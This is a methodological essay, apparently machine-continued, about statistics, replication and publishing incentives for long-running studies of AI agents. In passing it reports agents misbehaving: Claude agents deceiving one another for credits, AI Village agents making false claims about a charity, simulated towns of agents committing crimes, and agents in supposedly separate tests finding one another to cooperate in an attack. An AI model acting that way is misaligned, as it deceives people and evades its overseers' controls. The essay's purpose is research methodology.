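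Reviewers also have good reason to ask for standard baselines. When everyone uses the same test, a researcher can compare a new method with years of earlier work, and later researchers can build on the best one. In an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt notes that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. Although CIFAR-10 is narrow, the models that did best on it were largely the ones that did best on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web images, trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

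Long studies of AI systems rarely build on one another in this way. Each simulated town has its own rules, roles and definition of a crime, so nobody can say whether Grok's town was more violent than a town in another team's simulation. Vending-Bench 2 is an exception because it is a shared test, and reviewers who ask for comparisons could encourage researchers to create more like it.

The evidence from image recognition is less reassuring for today's language models, because a model may have seen questions similar to the test questions during training, which can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared. This is easier with a model that researchers can download than with one they can reach only through a company's service.

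Rankings can also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked more than 55 models on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Dehghani and colleagues argue that the research community decides which tasks count, partly through peer review norms. A reviewer who insists on the usual benchmark may therefore favour methods that happen to suit it.

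As models become more capable, researchers increasingly use one model to judge another, in both benchmarks and long studies. Emergence AI, for example, used a model to classify its agents' actions. Model judges tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for such biases with a small set of human judgements, but Hardt reports that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Researchers who give a very long log to a model therefore still need careful human checking.

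The most serious limit for safety is that scores carry over from one test to another much less reliably than rankings do. A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which of two methods to build on, but a developer writing a safety case needs to know how often a system will fail in a month of use. Even a system that ranks first on every benchmark can fail too often.

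## Why these studies are noisy and hard to replicate

A developer who wants to know how often a group of agents fails has to run the whole group many times. By the time another team tries to repeat the study, the models may have changed or become unavailable.

### What counts as one observation

The five towns in Emergence World produced 70,489 logged actions, but the actions in a town depend on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent actions would.

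*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the same problem in computer networking. A researcher who simulates a network once and records a million packets has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently. Emergence AI assigned models to whole towns, so the unit in a comparison of Grok's town with Claude's is the town, and the study has one observation of each. The unit also depends on the question. To test whether newer models cooperate better than older ones, researchers would have to count each model once, however many towns they ran with it.

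### The design effect

Some outcomes belong to individual agents, such as how many lies each one tells. For these, a town of ten agents may carry more information than a single observation, though less than ten. How much more depends on how similar the agents in one run are. Statisticians calculate a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of agents per run, and ρ is their correlation, the share of all variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information.

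With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be too narrow by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a town of 1,000 agents provides only about as much information as two independent agents.

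Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a model private briefing notes and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussion, each copy answered an unrelated ten-question personality questionnaire. The correlation between copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, depending on the condition. At 0.13, the design effect is about 1.9, so eight agents provide about as much statistical information as four independent ones.

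Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found much more overlap when copies of a model debated the answers to test questions. The answers from 30 agents were about as varied as those from 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began. Teams of different models kept more variety, so the agents in a mixed town may be more independent than those in a town with one model.

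Agents can produce redundant results even when they don't communicate. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model carried about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for some outcomes and far too high for others, so researchers have to measure it for the outcome they are studying. This requires several runs, because the calculation compares variation between runs with variation within them.

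Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population should count as one observation. This rule is sensible when the correlation is unknown, although their own measurements suggest it is sometimes too strict. Their main finding concerns how much the agents changed. Copies that held discussions shifted their questionnaire answers, summed over five personality traits, by about 0.9 points more than copies that had the same notes but no discussion. But copies that spent the same number of steps writing alone showed about three quarters of that extra shift, and the remaining quarter could be chance. Most of the change may have come from a longer history, which any long-running agent acquires.

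Benchmark prompts can be correlated too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three, with this rough correction, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% instead of 0.3%. A benchmark team can fix this by writing more templates, which is easier than running the extra simulations that a study of a simulated town would need.

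### How many runs a comparison needs

Whether a town collapses is an outcome of the whole group, so each run provides only one data point. With one run per condition, researchers can't tell a real difference from luck.

A study with too few runs cannot reach statistical significance in a permutation test, however large the effect. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments of condition labels to runs that would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With one run in each of two conditions, there are two assignments, and they give equally large differences in opposite directions, so the two-sided p-value is always 1. With three runs per condition, there are 20 assignments, and even perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Getting below 0.05 requires at least four runs per condition.

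A handful of runs can be enough when the effect is large and the outcome is a number. Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with discussion to five without in one of their two scenarios. Every run with discussion showed more change than any run without it. This is the most extreme of the 1,287 possible ways to divide the runs into those groups, which gives a p-value of 0.0008.

Rare or modest differences in a yes-or-no outcome take far more runs. Suppose 20% of towns collapse under one set of rules and 50% under another. A team wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

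n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 38.5

where 0.35 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values for the chosen significance and power. The team needs 39 runs per condition, or 78 in all. At 15 days each, that is 1,170 run-days, almost 16 times the total for the five towns that Emergence AI reported. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger difference.

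| Collapse rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Run-days for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 294 | 8,820 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 | 1,170 |
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 300 |

The 1,170 run-days would take more than three years if the towns ran one after another. Running all 78 at once would take 15 days but require the same number of model calls. The actual cost would be somewhat lower, because a town that collapses on the fourth day needs no more computing.

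Repeated runs are practical in some simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on single runs. It reports 30 independent runs, each simulating 30 days on a technology forum, and compares them with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a real forum. The real periods all come from the history of one community, so they may contain fewer than 30 independent observations.

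### Models withdrawn before anyone can repeat the study

A second team could supply some of the missing runs if it could still use the same models. Researchers usually reach commercial models over the internet, and the companies regularly withdraw old ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. The company has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make past ones publicly available again.

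Companies give different amounts of notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI sets minimum periods by type of model, while Google announces changes in a public log. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about one preview model and was told that users would get at least two weeks' notice. According to the blogger Willison, xAI, which makes Grok, gave about two weeks' notice before withdrawing several models in May 2026. He quoted a developer who had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast. xAI first told customers that requests to the old models would stop working, but its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* describes an automatic redirect.

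| Company | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | The model no longer accepts them |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews | A newer model answers some of them |
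| xAI | About 2 weeks in May 2026 | A newer model answers them |

Notice periods for retiring models are short compared with the time it takes to publish. Suppose a team began a 15-day run on 1 April 2026, submitted the paper to NeurIPS on 6 May and learned the decision on 24 September. If the company announced the model's retirement on the day the run began, Anthropic's minimum notice would expire on 31 May, just after reviewers started work. OpenAI's six months would end a week after the decision and two months before the conference.

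Most models last longer than the minimum notice. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its version name. A year is long enough to repeat a 15-day simulation but not a year-long study. Some models last only weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, so an eight-week study that started on the release date would have ended on the day the model was replaced.

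Emergence World shows how quickly a published study can become hard to repeat. The paper appeared in May 2026, the same month xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5-mini shuts down on 11 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the Grok town, the GPT-5-mini town or the mixed town exactly through the companies' standard services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 will remain available until at least 17 February 2027. Akkil and colleagues anticipated the problem and plan to document the closest successor when a model is retired.

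Researchers can lose access to models even when a study is short. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models that ended on 11 June 2026. The first models were withdrawn five days later, and ten were gone by the time of an audit on 17 August. Some models had failed during the original test, and the researchers could no longer find out why.

Besides model retirement, authors themselves create some of the obstacles to replication. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies that used commercial language models. Only five were fit to be reproduced, of which two reproduced partially and three not at all. The causes included retired models, missing instructions and code that would not run. In a wider set of 85 articles, eight identified the model only by a general label such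 as "ChatGPT". Better records would help, but *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) notes that a reproducibility gap remains even when authors report the exact model, version, date and prompts.

### Changes that produce no error message

A replacement model is a bigger risk to a replication than a missing one, because the code still runs. A team that downloaded Emergence AI's configuration today and requested Grok 4.1 Fast would get Grok 4.3. Unless the team had read xAI's notice, it might believe it had repeated the Grok town and report a different outcome as a failed replication. Anthropic's error messages are less convenient for businesses, but they protect researchers from this mistake.

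The model can also change during a study. When Zheng and colleagues extended their experiment to a DeepSeek model, they used one model name for the runs with discussion and another for the runs without it, and they did not record the exact versions. Any difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the discussion or from a change of model. This risk is greater in long studies because the model can be updated more times before they end.

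Companies also change a model's settings and who can use it. Researchers often set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero to reduce variation. In July 2026 Google marked this setting for removal, and Anthropic dropped it from the version of its interface dated 21 October. In September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before. A team that used these models in an old study can therefore rerun it, but an independent team may be unable to.

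Agents depend on software, often called a scaffold, that passes them information and carries out their actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents. The choice of scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed which models ranked highest. Scaffolds are also updated. In September 2026, Google released a new version of an agent that it hosts for customers, which added search tools and changed how the agent edits files. Google scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later.

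Some of the variation comes from outside the software. Agents in Emergence World could read the news, browse the web and see the current weather in New York. Akkil and colleagues note that researchers can switch these feeds off to make a run repeatable, although the town then resembles a real deployment less closely.

Researchers can't repeat a study of people from the same starting conditions. A team could recruit another 3,160 participants for a second eight-week study of covert persuasion, but the new group would have more experience with chatbots than the first, and the economic policy might have become more or less controversial. The café in Stockholm had one opening week. A second café in another city would provide another observation, but with different customers, rents and competitors.

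### Same code, new models or the same pattern

How much these obstacles matter depends on what a team wants to repeat. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a result, which means analysing the existing data again, from replicating it, which means repeating the experiment to collect new data. Reproducing a result does not require access to the models. Emergence AI has released the logs of its five reported runs, so anyone can check the crime counts, including those that differ between the paper and the website, even after the models are no longer available.

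Rerunning the same code with the same models is the best way to find out how much of a result was luck. The actions will differ between runs because chance affects each choice, so the aim is to learn how outcomes vary. Model retirement hurts this kind of replication most. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a model they can download and keep, as Zheng and colleagues did for their main experiment.

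Repeating a study with new models tests whether its result is general. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, did this for the benchmark in which agents share a fishing lake or a pasture. They confirmed that large models could preserve the resource with or without a prompt to consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way, while smaller models failed without it. They then tried mixed groups, instructions in Japanese, and a version in which agents had to share out something harmful. Such extensions are much easier for this benchmark than for a simulated town because it doesn't have to run for weeks.

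A successful replication with new models is more informative than another run of the old ones, because the result held despite a change that might have removed it. A failed replication is hard to interpret. If a town of Grok 4.3 agents survived for 15 days, the original collapse might have been bad luck, the newer model might be less violent, or the scaffold might have changed. To separate luck from the change of model, researchers would need many runs of both models, but the old one is no longer available.

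Several small tests can provide stronger evidence together than any one of them does alone. Zheng and colleagues tested five more models with only three runs per condition in each scenario, too few for any single comparison to reach significance. But the average effect was positive for all five models, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time (0.5^5), or 6% without the DeepSeek model, whose version changed between conditions. In later, larger tests on another set of models, all the effects were positive, but only some were statistically significant.

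A team can also try to reproduce only the qualitative pattern. Deck and colleagues had groups of AI agents repeat a well-known experiment in which people agree on how to distribute income before learning what their own income will be. Like the human groups, the AI groups favoured maximizing overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off. However, they agreed on this principle much more often, and their judgements changed with the choice of model and the language of the agents' persona descriptions.

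For safety decisions, the pattern often matters most. A developer about to release a new model has little use for the exact crime rate in a town run by a model that is no longer sold, but would want to know whether towns keep collapsing whichever model runs them. However, a vague pattern such as "the agents had trouble cooperating" is too easy to confirm, because it would fit nearly every town. A prediction such as "more than half the agents will die within seven days" can turn out to be wrong, provided the team writes it down before the run.

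### Noise as a reason for rejection

A reviewer would be right to reject a paper for these reasons if it ranks four models by violence based on one town each, however much work the researchers did. Accepting it could mislead companies that are choosing a model. Spending the same money on 1,000 independent short tests would at least answer a narrower question properly.

The objection is weaker against a paper whose claims are limited to what its runs can support. It can also do harm if reviewers respond to noise by demanding statistically significant results. In the earlier example, the towns had collapse rates of 20% and 50%. If a team can run each town only ten times, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, will find a significant difference only if the observed rates differ by at least 50 percentage points. The team has about a 13% chance of getting such a result, and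 its estimate would then exaggerate the true difference of 30 points by at least 20. If conferences accepted only the significant results from studies of this size, every estimate they published would overstate the difference.

Rejected runs are also lost to anyone who might have pooled them. If 39 teams each ran one town under each set of rules, with the same software and models, together they would have enough data to distinguish a 20% rate from a 50% rate, although no single team could publish a convincing comparison. Pooling works only if the teams report their runs whatever the outcome, and in enough detail for others to combine them.

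### What a single run can establish

A single run can show that something is possible or disprove a universal claim. The attack on Hugging Face happened once, but it showed that agents in supposedly separate tests can find one another and cooperate. One town in which Claude agents deceived each other for credits is enough to disprove the claim that they never do.

It says very little about how often. Suppose a town collapses in each of k independent runs. As with the rule of three, setting the chance of that record, p^k, equal to 5% gives a 95% bound, here a lower one, on the true collapse rate p:

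p = 0.05^(1/k)

If the only run collapses, the lower bound on the collapse rate is 5%, so the rate could be anything from 5% to 100%. Three collapses in three runs raise the bound to 37%, and five in five raise it to 55%. Likewise, a town that survives its only run could belong to a type that collapses up to 95% of the time.

Akkil and colleagues mention "several" runs of each town. If that meant three, and all the Grok towns collapsed, readers could conclude that the collapse rate was at least 37%. Reporting the number of runs and how many agents survived each one would have taken a few lines and no extra computing.

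These bounds assume that researchers chose the outcome before they looked at the data. Someone who searches tens of thousands of actions will always find a strange event, so finding one in the only run shows that the event is possible but is not evidence that it is common.

Detailed logs from a single run can partly explain why something happened by letting researchers trace how one event led to another, as with the AI Village's false claims about Heifer International. But researchers can't tell from the logs whether the agents would still have inflated the charity's reply if they had kept the original email instead of a summary. To learn that, they would have to run the campaign repeatedly, with and without summaries.

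## How scarce these studies are, and how much publishing explains

Researchers have made several counts of papers about interacting agents and AI systems in use, and most of the counts are low. None sorts studies by duration, so the evidence for a shortage of long studies is indirect.

### Counts of multi-agent evaluations

For a 2025 survey, a college student searched Google Scholar for papers on evaluating language models in multi-agent settings and had OpenAI's o1 model screen the first 500 results. The model kept 85, and the student read these and kept 29. The student found three more through reference lists and colleagues, for a total of 32.

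Of the 32 papers, 26 measured miscoordination, about half covered conflict, and five covered collusion. All five collusion papers used party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players belong to secret teams and are supposed to deceive one another. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents can collude than of whether they would.

The search looked only for multi-agent work, so the 32 papers' 6% share does not apply to AI research as a whole. It also missed blog posts, company reports and anything beyond the first 500 results. To check the screening, the student read 30 papers and found that o1 had missed no relevant ones. o1 judged 17% of the whole set relevant. At that rate, the 30 papers included only about five relevant ones, and a model that missed 45% of relevant papers would still have caught all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The survey recorded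 the type of failure but not the length of the run, so a paper on a Vending-Bench run of several thousand steps counts the same as a paper on a single party game.

Newer counts are larger. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, including 44 whose main purpose was evaluation. The same agents took part from start to finish in 42 of the 44. Ten used deception games or negotiations. Twenty-one of the evaluations tested failures that a single agent might also have, but only six ran a single agent for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the interaction made any difference in the other 15. Studies that show a group behaving worse than its members are therefore much rarer than studies with several agents.

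*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those of NeurIPS 2026. The model labelled 2,328 as safety papers and only 45 of these, or 1.9%, as multi-agent safety. Each paper received one label, so a paper about attacks on a group of agents may have been counted in another category. The count also leaves out rejected papers, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers turned down many multi-agent safety papers or few people wrote them.

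*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 47 of the 262 papers it reviews (18%) as multi-agent. The difference arises largely because this review covers only work on validating agents and similar autonomous systems. None of the 47 contributed a structured assurance argument of the kind a safety case needs. The review labels another 14 papers "temporal", meaning that they are about whether old test results still hold after a system or its surroundings change. These are not necessarily long studies, since a one-hour experiment could qualify.

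### Counts of research on systems in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

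Such words appeared in 4% of all company papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, and in 6% of the equivalent university papers, with credit for joint papers divided among institutions. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers concerned behavioural topics such as persuasion or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and none covered addiction or emotional attachment.

A keyword search is a crude way to find research on deployment. A short test of a model's answers to financial questions counts if its abstract contains "finance", while the abstract of a month-long study of an AI shopkeeper might contain none of the search terms. The count also excludes studies that companies didn't publish. It supports the claim that researchers neglected certain topics up to early 2025, but it doesn't measure how long their studies lasted.

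### More papers on long tasks, but few long runs

Much has changed since those two counts. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) tracks papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. The share that test agents or tool-using systems rose from 9% in January–August 2024 to 13% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, and their number rose from 152 to 1,624. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,547 papers from 2024 to July 2026 on agents that carry out long tasks. In most of their categories, 58% to 77% of the papers appeared in 2026.

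Other work comes closer to studying the failures that short tests miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) surveys 683 papers related to agents that change as they accumulate memories, tools and updates. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies from a live deployment of several agents. The claim that the field ignores these subjects was more accurate in 2024 than it is in 2026.

However, "long" in these papers usually refers to the number of steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it takes, regardless of how much time passes. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has 98 actions and lasts 22 minutes. Tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench take about 85 minutes on average, according to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026). EdgeBench has the longest real-time runs of these benchmarks, at 12 to 72 hours according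 to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). Emergence AI's towns ran for five times as long as the 72-hour maximum.

Most of these tests also stop when the agent reaches its goal, as *E-Commerce Bench* points out, so they can't show how an agent later uses the history it has built up. Some benchmarks avoid the wait by simulating time. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a company for 500 simulated days. When the researchers cut this to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with, so the shorter version showed the same basic weakness.

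The totals also overstate how much work there is on why agents fail over long periods. Only 10 of the first 1,419 papers that Chen and colleagues collected were mainly about the theory of such failures, the reliability of long-running agents or their oversight. Nineteen further searches, aimed at this gap and two smaller ones, added 128 papers, so the first search had exaggerated the shortage. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) adds that most studies report one overall success rate and rarely show how success changes with task length.

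The gap has therefore narrowed in the topics studied but remains wide in how long the studies last. Many researchers began studying agents even though conferences kept their deadlines and short rebuttal periods, so these arrangements clearly didn't prevent work on long tasks. They may, however, have influenced how long researchers let the agents run.

### Rival explanations

Each explanation for the shortage fits some kinds of study better than others.

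| Explanation | Studies it would make scarce | Shortages it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Conference deadlines | Studies lasting weeks or months | Short multi-system studies |
| Running cost | Long runs, especially with many agents | Short tests of two or three agents |
| No access to deployment data | Outside studies of products in use | Simulated towns |
| Beliefs about which risks matter | Studies of whichever risks researchers discount | Long studies of risks they already take seriously |
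| Recent arrival of capable agents | Long agent runs before 2026 | Long studies of people who use chatbots |

Long runs are expensive however researchers publish them. Each task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses nearly ten million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge for their models. At that pace, ten agents working nonstop for 15 days would use about 25 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one such town would cost about $25,000, and the 78 towns needed to distinguish a 20% collapse rate from a 50% one would cost about $2 million. Emergence AI's agents were much less busy, so their towns would have cost far less, but repeating the runs would still multiply the cost.

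Cost could explain why researchers often study party games, which involve several agents and end quickly. It explains less well why companies publish so few of these studies, since they can afford far more computing than a university group. The AI researchers in the 2022 survey described earlier also gave up projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power, though most of them were not running large numbers of agents at the time.

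Strauss and colleagues put more weight on access to data. Companies can see how millions of people use their products and where the products fail, while outside researchers have to work with incident databases, old chat logs and tests of public models. This is a good explanation for the lack of independent research on deployed products. It doesn't apply to a simulated town, which anyone with enough money can build.

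By this count, companies publish proportionately less deployment research than universities do, even though they have better access, so access can't be the only obstacle. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because evidence of harm can hurt sales or help someone suing the company. A company worried about this would have reason to withhold a long study even if conferences were eager to accept it. The low count may therefore reflect unpublished studies as well as studies that were never done.

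### A field that expected one powerful system

Researchers may also neglect multi-system studies because they consider other dangers more important. A post on a forum for AI safety researchers argued this after the attack on Hugging Face, and traced the neglect to the field's early years, when writers on AI risk mostly imagined one superintelligent system. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world with several such systems but thought it would be unstable. If several systems are only a stage on the way to one, it makes sense to study the one. Later work took a world of many systems more seriously, but theory about it remained less developed than theory about a single system.

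According to the post, OpenAI failed to monitor a kind of danger that researchers had already described, and much of the discussion afterwards wrongly treated the attack as a warning about takeover by a single model. The post's evidence is examples, not a count of forum posts. Some of the articles it criticizes describe the attack as a failure of many agents, and one has "AI swarms" in its title.

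Forum writers have no reviewers asking for ablations and no submission deadlines, so if they also neglected interacting systems, conference rules can't be the whole cause. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many forum writers also publish at conferences, and they discuss the experiments that exist. A shortage that began at conferences could therefore spread to the forum even without similar rules there.

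Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They listed multi-agent safety among the areas with few or no papers, and did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to pursue it. Anthropic has since published experiments on groups of agents, and OpenAI's incident has given it an obvious reason to do the same.

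These laboratories face weaker conference pressure than universities, but they still face some. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Google DeepMind researchers on 107 of the conferences' safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Companies have also produced several of the longest studies, including Project Vend, Emergence World and the café in Stockholm. This could be because conferences discourage such work elsewhere, or simply because long studies require money and staff.

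Researchers' interests can change quickly while the publishing system stays the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while papers on robustness, defences, capability control and threats rose from 18% to 60%. It links the change to the spread of chat models. The 2020 shares are imprecise because there were so few safety papers then, but a change this large suggests that researchers follow the technology. They don't follow every use of it equally, though. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that technical researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, two harms that develop slowly.

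### Recent agents and older chatbots

Until recently, few agents were worth studying for weeks. *SentinelBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the best models of early 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. By November 2026, METR had put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). These figures measure the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long an agent can keep running. Claude, for example, ran Anthropic's shop for a month in 2025, though not well. But if an agent fails within an hour, a long study has little else to observe.

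Publication delays make the recent shortage look worse. Papers submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 reach the conference only in December, and the conference count above does not include that meeting. It is too early to blame reviewers for the absence of studies submitted this recently.

This excuse doesn't work for research on chatbot users, because ChatGPT has been available since 2022. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled studies that followed users for between three and twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and the sharing of personal information. According to the paper, psychologists, behavioural scientists and human-computer interaction researchers have led this work, while natural language processing researchers have so far mostly stayed out of it.

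All these fields had access to the same technology at about the same time, so its novelty can't explain the difference. Deadlines alone can't explain it either, because human-computer interaction researchers also publish much of their work through conferences with fixed deadlines, yet they run studies that last for weeks. The difference may come from training, the questions researchers ask, or the kind of evidence reviewers accept. In every field, long studies lose participants, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently.

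The comparison weakens the claim that a conference calendar by itself prevents long studies, but machine learning reviewers' expectations may still discourage them. Psychology reviewers know how to judge a month-long study of 200 people, while a machine learning reviewer is more likely to ask for a single simulated town to be run again.

### What the existing publication data can test

Mirto and colleagues recorded which of their 262 papers had passed peer review by the end of March 2026. The share was 57 of 105 for papers on agents' behaviour (54%), 22 of 47 for multi-agent papers (47%) and 10 of 14 for temporal papers (71%). If reviewers disliked multi-agent work, its share should be lower, and it is. But the difference from behavioural papers is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of

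√(0.54 × 0.46/105 + 0.47 × 0.53/47) ≈ 0.087

or almost 9 points. Chance could easily produce it. Many of the unreviewed papers may also have been waiting for a decision, and about half of all the papers that came from only one database came from IEEE's engineering library. The figures are therefore no evidence of bias at ICML or NeurIPS, and they are too imprecise to rule it out.

Research on position papers, another unusual kind of paper, suggests that scarcity can begin with what researchers submit. Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined 191 of these papers, which argue for a point of view, in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*. About 75% criticized an existing practice and only 17% proposed a new direction, but reviewers gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 6.24 and 6.29 out of 10. Among the papers available to the researchers, the imbalance came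 from what was submitted, not how reviewers rated it.

Long studies could be scarce for the same reason, if authors who expect a hostile review never write the paper. Yang, Li and Liu suggest that career incentives steer authors towards criticism, but they don't test this. Their comparison also excludes papers that editors rejected without review and rejected papers that authors withdrew, because neither are public.

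### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To compare acceptance rates for long and short studies in ICLR's archive, someone would have to record how long each experiment ran and match long studies with short ones of the same quality. Reviewers' scores can't be used to measure quality, because a prejudice against long studies would lower the scores too. Independent readers could judge how much each paper teaches, although they might share the prejudice.

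The number of long papers would limit what this comparison could detect. Suppose the archive contained 100, each matched with five short ones, and the usual acceptance rate was 27%. The standard error of the difference would be

√[0.27 × 0.73 × (1/100 + 1/500)] ≈ 0.049

The true difference in acceptance rates would have to be about 14 points, or 2.8 times the standard error, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap that large, reviewers would have to accept long papers only half as often as short ones. A milder disadvantage, such as an acceptance rate of 22% against 27%, would probably go undetected but could still matter when combined with losses at earlier stages.

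An experiment could isolate reviewers' preferences with fewer papers. Researchers could write summaries of imaginary studies, vary only the length of the run, and assign the versions to reviewers at random. If reviewers scored a 15-day study below a one-day study with the same question, findings and number of runs, the length must have caused the difference. A second experiment could compare one 15-day run with 15 one-day runs, which is closer to the choice a real team faces. The design's weakness is that reviewers may be more generous to an imaginary study than to a 60-page log.

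Tracking rejected long studies would show whether rejection delays research or ends it. Researchers could take papers on long and short studies that ICLR rejected in the same year and search for them two years later in other conferences, journals and preprint archives. If both kinds reappear equally often, rejection delays long studies but does not keep them from readers. The later versions would also show whether authors had shortened the runs and added models in response to reviews.

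Neither method can find studies that nobody started. For those, the most useful event would be a change of rules at one venue, such as a longer response period or a separate standard for studies with few runs. Researchers could then compare the share of long submissions before and after the change, and subtract any change at a similar venue that kept its rules:

effect = (after − before, new rules) − (after − before, old rules)

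If long studies rose from 1% to 4% of submissions at a venue that changed its rules, and from 1% to 2% at one that didn't, the estimated effect of the change would be two percentage points. Subtracting the second venue's rise helps account for influences that affect both, such as cheaper models and more capable agents. NeurIPS changed some of its rules for 2026, which may make such a comparison possible.

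A rise in long studies at one venue could still consist of papers that authors would otherwise have sent to another. The formula would then count the same papers twice, as a gain at the first venue and a loss at the second. Researchers would need to check whether the total number of long studies had grown. They would also need to check when the teams had begun them, since a study already under way when the organisers announced the new rules can't have started because of them.

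## Ways to get long-run evidence from fewer or shorter runs

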